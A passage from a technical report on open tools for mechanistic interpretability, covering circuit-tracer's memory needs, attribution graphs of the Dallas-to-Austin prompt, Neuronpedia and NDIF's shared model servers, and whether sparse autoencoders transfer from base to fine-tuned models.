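|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, per-layer, 16,384 features per layer | 5 GB | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT, 98,304 features per layer | 5 GB | 12 GB | 159 GB |
| Qwen3-14B, per-layer, 163,840 features per layer | 30 GB | 67 GB | 67 GB |

Hanna and colleagues therefore leave the decoders on disk by default and load them only when the calculation needs them. They say this requires about as much memory as the model alone. That is about right for the smallest set in the table, but the Qwen3-14B encoders still need more than twice as much memory as the model. The library can also load the encoders only as needed. One layer's encoder takes less than 2 GB, so with this option Qwen3-14B could fit on a processor with 40 GB, the most that they recommend for larger models. However, attribution runs more slowly when less of the transcoders is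 held in memory.

Circuit-tracer's developers recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B, the amount on Google Colab's free GPUs. In November 2025 it was the only model they offered on Colab, though users could draw graphs, label them and run interventions. The narrow per-layer transcoders fit easily on the free GPUs. The large cross-layer transcoder's encoders would not fit in memory alongside the model unless they also stayed on disk.

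These savings apply mainly to models that run on TransformerLens, the library that circuit-tracer uses by default. For other models it uses NDIF's nnsight library, an option that Hanna and colleagues still describe as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. A model that TransformerLens doesn't support may therefore need more memory than its size suggests.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic researchers first traced the Dallas prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They link to a saved Neuronpedia graph that uses Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. The graph has 22 features selected for closer study, 19 of them sorted into five groups.

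| Group's label | Token where the features are active | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 2 | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18, 19 |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The Texas features are active on the word "Dallas". Attention then carries this information to the last token, "is", where the model has to produce a capital city.

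To test this account, the authors used their larger CLT for the Texas-to-California intervention described earlier. They suppressed the Texas features at the "Dallas" token and confined all the changes to layers 16 to 21, late enough for the altered features to have an effect. The table shows the model's most likely next tokens. (The authors' chart labels the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a slightly different wording from the one in their text.)

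| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | at most 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | at most 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The rows for "not" and "the" are evidence that multipliers as large as −4 and 10 did not simply damage the model. Damage would probably have disturbed these generic continuations too, but "not" kept the same probability and "the" lost about a percentage point. Most of the change was from Austin to Sacramento and "San", presumably the start of another Californian city's name.

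A simpler test suppresses one group without adding another state. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (August 2025), Lin showed that suppressing the Texas group made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the capital group made it answer "Texas". Each step still worked without the other, as expected if the model looks up the state and its capital separately. Lin, who created Neuronpedia, calls this strong evidence but not proof.

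The model uses both the two-step route and a learned association between Dallas and Austin. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 review by researchers at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the Gemma graph also has shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. These shortcuts may be one reason Austin kept almost 9% after the intervention.

### What Neuronpedia adds

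Neuronpedia lets people do most of this in a browser. A user types a prompt, and a few seconds later the site returns a graph with a label for each feature. Clicking a feature opens a page with the texts that activate it most strongly, the tokens it makes more likely, and a box for testing new text. For Gemma 2 2B, the user can also group features in the graph and steer them, including features that were not active on the prompt. Lin used this to add a California feature to the Dallas graph and got "Sacramento".

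According to Neuronpedia, visitors can search more than 50 million features by the meaning of their labels, or enter a passage to see which features it activates most. Every feature page has its own link. Links to graphs also store the selected features, groups and labels, so a colleague can open the same analysis and check it.

Lin started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site was once a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 to concentrate on tools for researchers, and the site introduced an API that March.

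On 31 March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and more than 4 terabytes of its data. Decode publishes both under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so a group can run a private copy with its own model and dictionaries. A group can also upload graphs to the public site without using circuit-tracer, as researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI did with graphs of small models.

Users of the graph tool had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after its release, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). Lindsey and colleagues put the total at just over 7,000 by early August, so the pace had fallen sharply. Many of the first graphs probably came from people trying the tool out, and neither total shows how many graphs led to research.

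Both projects have changed several times since then. The latest large change came in August 2026, when Lin released the new software that runs Neuronpedia's models (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026).

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First release of circuit-tracer, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Version 0.2.0 adds CLTs and uses less memory; Neuronpedia adds steering within graphs, and graphs for Qwen3-4B | Lin |
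| November 2025 | Ready-made transcoders available for Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B | Hanna and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Version 0.3.1 works with any model in the Transformers library once the user maps its parts; Neuronpedia adds Gemma 3 graphs | Chanin and colleagues |
| April 2026 | circuit-tracer accepts Top-K transcoders, including a set from Meta researchers; Neuronpedia adds attention features for Qwen3-1.7B | Lin and colleagues |
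| August 2026 | Neuronpedia runs circuit tracing on interp-engine | Lin |

### The work that people still do

A graph takes seconds to draw but can take much longer to understand. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher has to work out what the important features represent, decide which belong together, and choose an experiment that could prove the explanation wrong.

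Machine-written labels help with the first of these jobs. Neuronpedia's earlier labelling method relied mainly on the tokens on which a feature was most active, so it often missed features that predict the next token. In one case, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled a feature "citation numbers", although the next token was always "8". In June 2025 Lin introduced a method that also shows the labelling model the tokens that follow and the outputs the feature promotes, and this method labelled the same feature "say 8".

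The new method also improved the label of a feature in the Dallas graph (layer 21, feature 5943). The old label was a mix of locations, political words and code, and the new one is "cities". In the saved graph, the feature belongs to the group for capital cities. The new label is correct, but a person reading the graph still has to work out why a feature for cities is active at that point. Lin also warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns across longer texts.

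People mislabel features too. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they still misread features for arithmetic. From example texts alone, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. They found the mistake by testing the feature on every two-digit addition problem, but a feature for something like harmful requests can't be tested on every possible input.

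Grouping has been harder to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their directions and by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The right group depends on the question. On the acronym prompt, three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts belonged together only because the word starts with D.

Some research needs less of this work because the researchers know what they are looking for. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used circuit-tracer on five Qwen3 models to study whether the models plan a word before they output it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen read some of the graphs by hand, found features for the planned word, and wrote a rule to find similar features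 in the other graphs. A feature had to be active on the last token of the prompt and either promote the planned word or have it in five of its ten most activating texts.

Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to choose it. The rule made it possible to test whole sets of examples without labelling every graph, but the hand-read graphs were needed to know what to look for, so the rule would be of little use to someone with no hypothesis about the circuit.

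### Where the graphs fall short

Freezing attention makes the arithmetic exact, but the graph then omits why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model will often predict "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for such a prompt showed information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model had attended to that word. Similarly, their graph for a multiple-choice question traced the answer to the letter B without showing how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. They describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

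Explaining attention is harder than explaining an MLP because the score that determines where a head looks depends on two activations at once, one at the current token and one at the earlier token. If the current token's activation is a sum of features with strengths $a_p$ and directions $d_p$, and the earlier token's is a sum with strengths $b_q$ and directions $d_q$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{p,q} a_p \, b_q \; d_p^{\top} M \, d_q$$

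where $M$ is fixed by the head's weights. Each term belongs to a pair of features. In the Aunt Sally example, an important pair might be "this word is Aunt" at the current token and "the previous word was Aunt" at the earlier one. With a hundred active features at each token, a single head has 10,000 pairs to consider for those two tokens alone.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Llama Scope, also trains sparse replacements for the attention layers. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces a layer's heads with a much larger set of simple ones, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and traced a circuit for the Aunt Sally type of prediction. The model was too weak to show more interesting behaviour.

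Lin and colleagues' attention graphs for Qwen3-1.7B use these features, and one of the graphs covers the Dallas prompt. Selecting an attention feature shows the individual features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention pattern. This directly addresses the objection about frozen attention, but anyone using another model first needs Lorsa trained for that model, as well as transcoders.

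Errors can also hide important parts of a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed later work on open models and found that many graphs had too many errors to trace the important circuits.

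Better transcoders reduce the errors. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders that had the same number of features. This matters for users of the free tools because most ready-made sets are per-layer. Adding a skip path doesn't seem to be an easy substitute. Lindsey and colleagues found that it reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 without improving the replacement score, though it helped somewhat on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

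Training a CLT is affordable for a small model but quickly becomes expensive for larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 to train one with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours to train one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. At the rental prices of $2.74 to $3.99 an hour used earlier, the first would cost about $600 to $800 and the second $10,500 to $15,300, not counting failed runs.

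The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress others that would make the model decline to answer. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". Finding such features can therefore depend on choosing a good second prompt.

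Even a complete graph explains only one prediction. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not the model's general method for adding two numbers. Finding that method requires comparing many graphs, and Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to combine them into one account of a task. One early attempt is circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael Kenney that Lin and colleagues featured in April 2026. It looks for recurring patterns of connections in attribution graphs, a technique borrowed from systems biology.

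Long prompts take more compute and memory because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens, and the adjacency matrix grows with the square of the number of features. At a hundred active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have 100,000 features, and the full matrix would take 40 GB at 4 bytes per entry. The default limit of 7,500 features reduces the matrix to about 225 MB but leaves more than nine-tenths of the active features out of the graph. This may do little harm if a few features carry most of the influence, but much more if the influence is spread widely.

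When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens. Lin hoped people would compare the model's internal reasoning with the reasoning it writes out before answering, but written reasoning often runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The faster software Lin released in August 2026 allows higher limits, but tracing a whole answer would still take a separate graph for every token.

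## Shared servers for experiments inside large models

Researchers who want to run a new experiment on a model too big for their own machines need a server that accepts code. Neuronpedia doesn't accept code, but NDIF does. NDIF's builders argue that many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model that none of them could host.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues support this argument with a survey of 184 papers on the internals of open models, all cited in one review of the field. They recorded the largest model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 61% studied no model that scored above 40%. In 2019–20, the median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model. In 2024, the ratio was 10.3.

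The survey is good evidence that most research lagged behind the best open models, but weaker evidence that a lack of hardware was the reason. Researchers may also have chosen small models because they are quicker to work with, or to build on earlier findings about them.

### From a script to the server

Researchers using NDIF's nnsight library write an experiment's code inside a `trace` block. The example below removes one MLP layer's contribution and prints the model's next token, first for GPT-2 Small on the researcher's own computer and then for Llama 3.1 405B on NDIF. It uses the syntax of version 0.8.4, from November 2026, as documented in PyPI's *nnsight*.

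```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

prompt = "The capital of the state containing Dallas is"

# GPT-2 Small, on the researcher's own computer
small = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
with small.trace(prompt):
    small.transformer.h[6].mlp.output[:] = 0
    answer = small.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
print(small.tokenizer.decode(answer))

# Llama 3.1 405B, on NDIF
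CONFIG.set_default_api_key("KEY")
large = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B")
with large.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    large.model.layers[6].mlp.output[:] = 0
    answer = large.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
print(large.tokenizer.decode(answer))
```

The code inside the two blocks differs only in its layer names. The setting `remote=True` sends the second experiment to the server. Without `dispatch=True`, nnsight downloads a description of the model's parts but not its weights. The `.save()` call marks the one value to return, here the ID of the most likely token.

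In the original design, nnsight records the experiment as an intervention graph. At first, the lines in the block act on placeholders for the model's internal values rather than on real numbers, and nnsight adds a node to the graph for every operation on a placeholder. The model is also a graph of operations and values, so the experiment becomes a second graph attached to the first. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the connections getters, which carry values from the model into the experiment, and setters, which carry results back into the model.

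One example runs Llama 3.1 8B on two prompts, one about the city where the Colosseum is and the other about the city where the Louvre is. A getter reads the activation at the end of "Colosseum" in an early layer, and a setter writes it over the activation for "Louvre". This technique, called activation patching, makes the model answer "Rome" to the question about the Louvre.

The combined graph can't contain a loop. An experiment can copy a value from layer 5 to layer 20, but not from layer 20 to layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 has already finished when layer 20 runs. To do that, the researcher has to run the model twice. nnsight can bundle both runs into one request, called a session, so that the intermediate values stay on the server.

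nnsight sends the graph to NDIF as text. A large model's weights are spread over many processors, and each of them receives the whole graph. When the experiment needs an activation that is also spread out, the server assembles it, applies the user's operation and splits the result up again. The model then continues its run. At the end, the user's script fetches the saved values.

The graph also helps to keep users' experiments separate. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF's server adds a user's operations for one run only, and users can't change the shared weights.

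Later versions of nnsight instead capture the code in the block and run it in a separate thread, according to NDIF's *nnsight*, the documentation for version 0.6.2. The thread waits whenever the code needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. Researchers can therefore work with real numbers instead of placeholders, but they must request values in the order the model produces them. If the server runs captured Python the same way, safe sharing presumably depends more on how it restricts that code than it did with a graph.

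### Why sharing one copy saves money

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so storing the weights alone takes 11 H100s. Servers usually hold eight, so a group would probably rent two servers, or 16 H100s. At the earlier prices of $2.74 to $3.99 per processor-hour, renting them costs $44 to $64 an hour, or about $32,000 to $47,000 a month.

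A single experiment uses very little of that time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on Llama 3.1 70B with a batch of 32 examples in about 2 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same experiment on the 405B model would take about 12 seconds and cost 15 to 21 cents in computing.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 such experiments in an eight-hour day. Renting the processors for the day costs $350 to $510, but they are busy for only 40 minutes, which accounts for $29 to $43 of the rent. Most of the money pays for keeping the model in memory while the researcher reads results and writes code. In principle, 12 such researchers could share the machines for the same total rent.

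In practice, they would get in each other's way. If requests arrive at random, each takes $s$ seconds and the server is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

With six researchers, the server is busy half the time and the average wait is 6 seconds. With 11, it is busy 92% of the time and the wait is just over a minute. That is still a small delay for access to such a model, but the calculation assumes short experiments, and a single hour-long job would occupy the server for as long as 300 of them.

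NDIF's users shared the loaded weights but took turns using them, so requests had to queue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. They planned to combine several users' requests in a single run of the model.

The table gives their measurements, published in 2024 and 2025, of activation patching on a researcher's own H100 machine and through NDIF. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the number of runs after which the researcher's own machine has saved enough time to make up for loading the model.

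| Model | Own machine: load | Own machine: each run | NDIF: set up | NDIF: each run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 1.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.4 s | 0.63 s | 2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.5 s | 0.26 s | 0.3 s | 0.55 s | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.33 s | 0.5 s | 1.00 s | 9 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 1.89 s | 0.4 s | 2.74 s | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 1.99 s | 0.7 s | 2.37 s | 114 |

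The paper's conclusion that remote execution is faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more holds only if loading time is included. Once the model is in memory, the remote run is slower at every size, and someone who works with one model all day loads it only once. The main advantage of NDIF is therefore that the researcher doesn't have to pay for the processors. The measurements support that case well, since the delay on a 70B model is only about 0.4 seconds per run, plus any time in the queue.

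Running the experiment next to the model, as NDIF does, also avoids a lot of network traffic. Petals, an older system, spreads a model over volunteers' computers. When a Petals user wants to change an activation, the system has to send it to the user's machine and back during the run. In a test on matching hardware, NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

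### What NDIF offers and who can use it

NDIF has a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and its machines are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In April 2026 NDIF listed nodes with Nvidia H200 and A40 processors on the centre's Delta cluster. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold the 405B model.

The models on NDIF's front page that month were Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J 6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Llama 3.1 405B was the leading open model in the 2024 survey, but it is now more than two years old. A fixed set of models quickly becomes outdated, and NDIF has tried to move away from one. In autumn 2025, it invited applications for a "hot-swapping" pilot that would make more models available, including checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training (NDIF, 2025).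 Researchers can use checkpoints to study how a circuit forms, which they can't do with the finished model alone. By April 2026, NDIF offered on its website to load models on demand.

Anyone can install nnsight or set up a copy of the NDIF server on their own hardware, but access to NDIF's NSF-funded machines is restricted. NDIF requires educational and research users to have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, and to register through CILogin, a login service for academics. Using some models also requires their developer's permission, because nnsight has to fetch the model's description from Hugging Face, where the developer controls access.

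In April 2026 NDIF reported more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. The citation count doesn't measure how many papers relied on the shared machines, because many people run nnsight on their own processors and papers often cite a tool without using it.

### A European pilot

European researchers without a US collaborator could use the software but not the machines. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small university could host machines for them. They installed NDIF's server software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, on eight Nvidia A6000 processors with 48 GB of memory each. From 12 May to 25 June 2025, they gave free access to 16 researchers from seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants.

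The server mostly ran three models: GPT-2 Small on one processor, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on two and a 70-billion-parameter one on five. Models couldn't share a processor, so GPT-2 Small, whose weights are about a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied a processor with 48 GB of memory. At 16 bits, the weights of all three models fill only about 40% of the server's memory. Some of the rest was needed as working space, but the waste is substantial for a project meant to share hardware.

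Use grew slowly, then peaked at more than 700 requests in one day in late June. The server stayed up, but models sometimes froze, and some runs crashed when a model was split across several processors.

Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. The 70B model produces 8,192 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers. Saving every layer at 16 bits for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens produces about 131 GB, which would take 36 minutes to download at 60 MB a second, the network speed in the Petals test. Saving one layer at the last token of each prompt produces only 16 MB. Researchers can avoid most of the delay by doing more of the analysis on the server, if they know in advance what they want to measure.

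About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time, and another third estimated 30–50%. Heithoff and colleagues warn that few participants responded, and the percentages they report would fit a group of just six. They had also selected participants who needed a lot of computing. The pilot is decent evidence that a small team can run such a server, but it provides little evidence of how much time an average researcher would save.

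Participants had free access to a 70B model but mainly used GPT-2 and the 8B model, and the models they asked to have added included small ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3. This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that researchers study small models mostly because they can't run large ones. Six weeks is a short time to start a new project, some participants asked for larger models, and the 70B model was the most exposed to the crashes.

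The team also tried to run the software on an existing supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University. The software needed only small adjustments to work with AMD processors, but the supercomputer assigned machines for limited periods, while a shared model has to stay loaded. The supercomputer also didn't allow the kind of software container that NDIF uses. Europe's large public supercomputers therefore can't host a shared model like this without changing how they allocate time. After the pilot, the Ansbach server stayed open to selected users, and the team was negotiating for a cluster of H200s.

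### Free code or fixed access points

Neuronpedia has run its models on interp-engine since August 2026. While nnsight lets a researcher intervene at any module of a model, and even at single operations within a module, Lin gave interp-engine 34 defined access points, such as the residual stream after a layer. These have the same names in every supported model, so a script for one model needs few changes for another. NDIF's developers have a separate library for the same purpose, NNterp, which a 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, describes as a way to standardise methods across architectures.

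The fixed points also make the engine faster, because a server can prepare for 34 known points in advance, which is much harder to do for arbitrary code. interp-engine builds on vLLM, a program companies use to serve models to many users at once. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, so Lin added the other points while trying to preserve vLLM's speed.

Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration of one analysis tool on the same model, interp-engine ran about 7 times faster and produced the same output. The two figures probably differ because throughput counts the work done for many requests together, while the demonstration timed a single request.

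Transformers is a weak baseline because it wasn't designed to serve many users. Neither figure compares interp-engine with NDIF, and nnsight can also use vLLM. The results are strong evidence that researchers can read and change a large model's activations at close to normal serving speed. They don't show how much of that speed a free-form system would have to give up.

interp-engine's fixed points should be enough for most studies that read or steer the residual stream, attention outputs or MLP outputs, and its extra speed would be valuable over thousands of prompts. Someone testing a new idea about what happens inside an attention head may need a value that the fixed points don't cover, and would be better off with nnsight. interp-engine isn't a public server for running other people's code, but researchers can install it on their own processors or use the tools Neuronpedia has built on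 it. Lin and the other developers have checked its outputs on more than 50 models against other software.

### What remote users still lack

Remote execution is best suited to short experiments on a model that is already loaded. Some training is possible, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for training a probe or a small add-on to the model entirely on the server. But training a dictionary for one layer may require billions of activations, which would block a shared queue for days. Users of eDIF named the lack of support for remote dictionary training as one of its limitations.

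Free access also doesn't guarantee capacity. The operator decides which models to load and how long jobs can run. Users can't reserve the machine, even when they have a deadline, and response times depend on how heavily others are using it.

Researchers still cannot run these experiments on closed models, although the companies that own them could offer the same kind of access without revealing the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say their design allows this and encourage companies to adopt it.

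Users also have to supply their own dictionary, which is easy if they only want to follow one known feature. In many SAEs, a feature's strength depends only on one direction, a bias and a threshold. For a 70B model, the direction has 8,192 numbers (about 16 KB), so a script can send it with the experiment and get the strengths back. A full dictionary of 65,000 features for one layer of the same model has about 1.1 billion parameters and takes up 2 GB, which is too much to upload with every request.

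Attribution graphs are harder still, because they need transcoders for every layer in memory or on disk next to the model. A 2025 plan was to run circuit-tracer on NDIF. Circuit-tracer's nnsight option should make the connection easier, but as of May 2026 the instructions from Hanna and colleagues didn't cover running it remotely there. The ready-made transcoders they list also only cover models of up to 27 billion parameters. A researcher can patch activations in Llama 3.1 405B from a laptop, but would therefore have to train a set of transcoders before drawing an attribution graph for it.

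## Which research still needs independent compute

Google DeepMind chose the model, layers, training text and number of features for Gemma Scope. Researchers who download it can choose their own questions, but they need compute they control for any question that depends on changing one of those choices. Sceptics can therefore fairly say that access to Gemma Scope doesn't make researchers independent, though how much this matters depends on the kind of study.

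| Study | Do public releases cover it? | What the researcher still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or steering features in a supported model | Fully | A browser or one small GPU |
| Tracing a short prompt on a supported model | Fully | A browser or a free Colab machine |
| Tracing a long prompt | Partly | More memory, and time to read many graphs |
| Using wide dictionaries at many layers | Partly | Several large GPUs |
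| Studying a fine-tuned version of a supported model | Partly | A test of the dictionary, and sometimes more training |
| Studying an unsupported model | No | A new dictionary |
| Testing a new dictionary design | No | Many training runs |
| Comparing checkpoints from a model's training | No | A dictionary for each checkpoint, or a joint one |
| Checking whether the same features appear again | No | A second training run on the same text |

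Research on the dictionaries themselves needs the most training, because a new design has to be compared with older ones on the same model. For the 2025 review of circuit research, four teams divided the work of building and testing eleven types of transcoder. Lin thought this would have been burdensome for one team, even though these were well-equipped organisations.

New kinds of model also need new dictionaries. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They had to choose between training on activations from masked positions or visible ones, and tried both. For comparison, they trained new SAEs of the same width, on the same text, for two ordinary language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, although Llama Scope already covered a close relative of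 LLaMA-3-8B. They found that inserting an SAE into an early layer can improve a diffusion model's predictions, an effect that was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models. With off-the-shelf SAEs, they couldn't have ruled out that this difference came from how the SAEs were trained.

Compute alone isn't always enough to repeat a release. Alibaba trained Qwen-Scope on private text and, according to *Qwen-Scope*, discarded extremely large activations to keep training stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the exact cut-off is unspecified. An outside group with enough compute could train similar SAEs, but if its features differed from Alibaba's, it couldn't tell whether the text, the cut-off or chance was responsible.

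### Using a base model's dictionary on a fine-tuned version

Most people use chat models, but most public dictionaries are for base models. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test of whether this mismatch matters. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then applied each to the other model.

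Using the base model's SAE on the chat model worked well for Mistral-7B. Replacing the chat model's activations with SAE reconstructions raised the prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.78 with the chat SAE and to 1.80 with the base SAE. The base SAE needed more features per token, 126 instead of 101, and captured 61% of the variation in the activations instead of 69%. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results, but the swap failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually widely.

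Those figures leave out the largest activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from start markers and line breaks. The swapped SAEs reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread through the model. Kissane and colleagues fixed this by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model. The retrained SAE matched the reconstruction quality of a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, though they didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

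Researchers now often treat it as established that SAEs trained on a base model transfer to its instruction-tuned version. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies Gemma Scope's base SAEs directly to all 42 layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, citing Kissane and colleagues and a similar test by Lieberum and colleagues. The choice is understandable because Gemma Scope has SAEs for the instruction-tuned model at only three layers. However, a study of safety behaviour is especially likely to need chat-specific features, which a test of prediction loss can miss.

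Tests of individual features are more informative. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope to find a feature that signals incorrect code. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect detection, was 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the instruction-tuned one. Steering with a feature for correct code had a correction rate of 4.04% in the base model and 2.93% in the tuned one. Both features still worked in the tuned model, but the steering effect fell by more than a quarter. Without an SAE trained on the tuned model, it's hard to know whether the features had become less useful or the old dictionary fit the tuned model slightly less well.

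Reinforcement learning may disturb a dictionary even less. *SAEPO* (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the same maths and code texts before and after reinforcement learning. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most often active features were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. But very common features are probably the least likely to change, so this is weak evidence about rare features that the training might have affected most.

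Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each time only on text written by the previous generation. For comparison, they trained copies of both models on real text for just as long. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.13 times that of its comparison model, and Gemma's was 1.46 times that of its own.

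The original SAEs became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of models trained on their own output. In Gemma, layer 5 hardly changed relative to the comparison model, layer 12 changed moderately and layer 19 changed a lot. Testing transfer only at a middle layer, as Kissane and colleagues did, could therefore miss larger changes in later layers, although few fine-tuned models have had such damaging training.

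Further training of the SAEs almost removed the reconstruction gap. In Pythia, however, Gupte and colleagues found that a probe limited to the best one, two or five features still recognised concepts less well than in the comparison model, while a probe using all of the features did about as well. The information was still there, but it was spread over more features.

They explain how this can happen with a simplified SAE that has no threshold. If the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, at right angles to each other, the reconstruction of $x$ is $WW^\top x$. Rotating the directions with a matrix $Q$ gives

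$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top x = WQQ^\top W^\top x = WW^\top x$$

so the reconstruction is unchanged, but the feature strengths are different. A concept that one feature represented at strength 5 might now appear as two features at strengths 3 and 4. Real SAEs have some protection against this because training favours few active features, and in Gemma the further training largely repaired the probes. Each model also had only one training run per condition, so some of the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be chance.

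Keeping an old dictionary can even be an advantage. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and measured the effects with unchanged Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, so any change in feature strengths had to come from the model. But an old dictionary has no features for concepts the model learned during fine-tuning, so those concepts end up in the reconstruction error or as odd mixtures of old features.

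Researchers who want to find concepts that are new in a fine-tuned model usually train a crosscoder on the base and fine-tuned models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a crosscoder as a shared dictionary that shows how concepts change or emerge during fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some of the features for differences between the two models. In tests on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a specific behaviour, it found a feature for the behaviour in all ten, while an earlier method did so in six and standard crosscoders in at most five. All of these methods need training on the particular pair of models, so no general release can replace that training. The Delta-Crosscoder result doesn't show how many of the ten behaviours an ordinary released SAE would have revealed.

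### What one rented H100 can do

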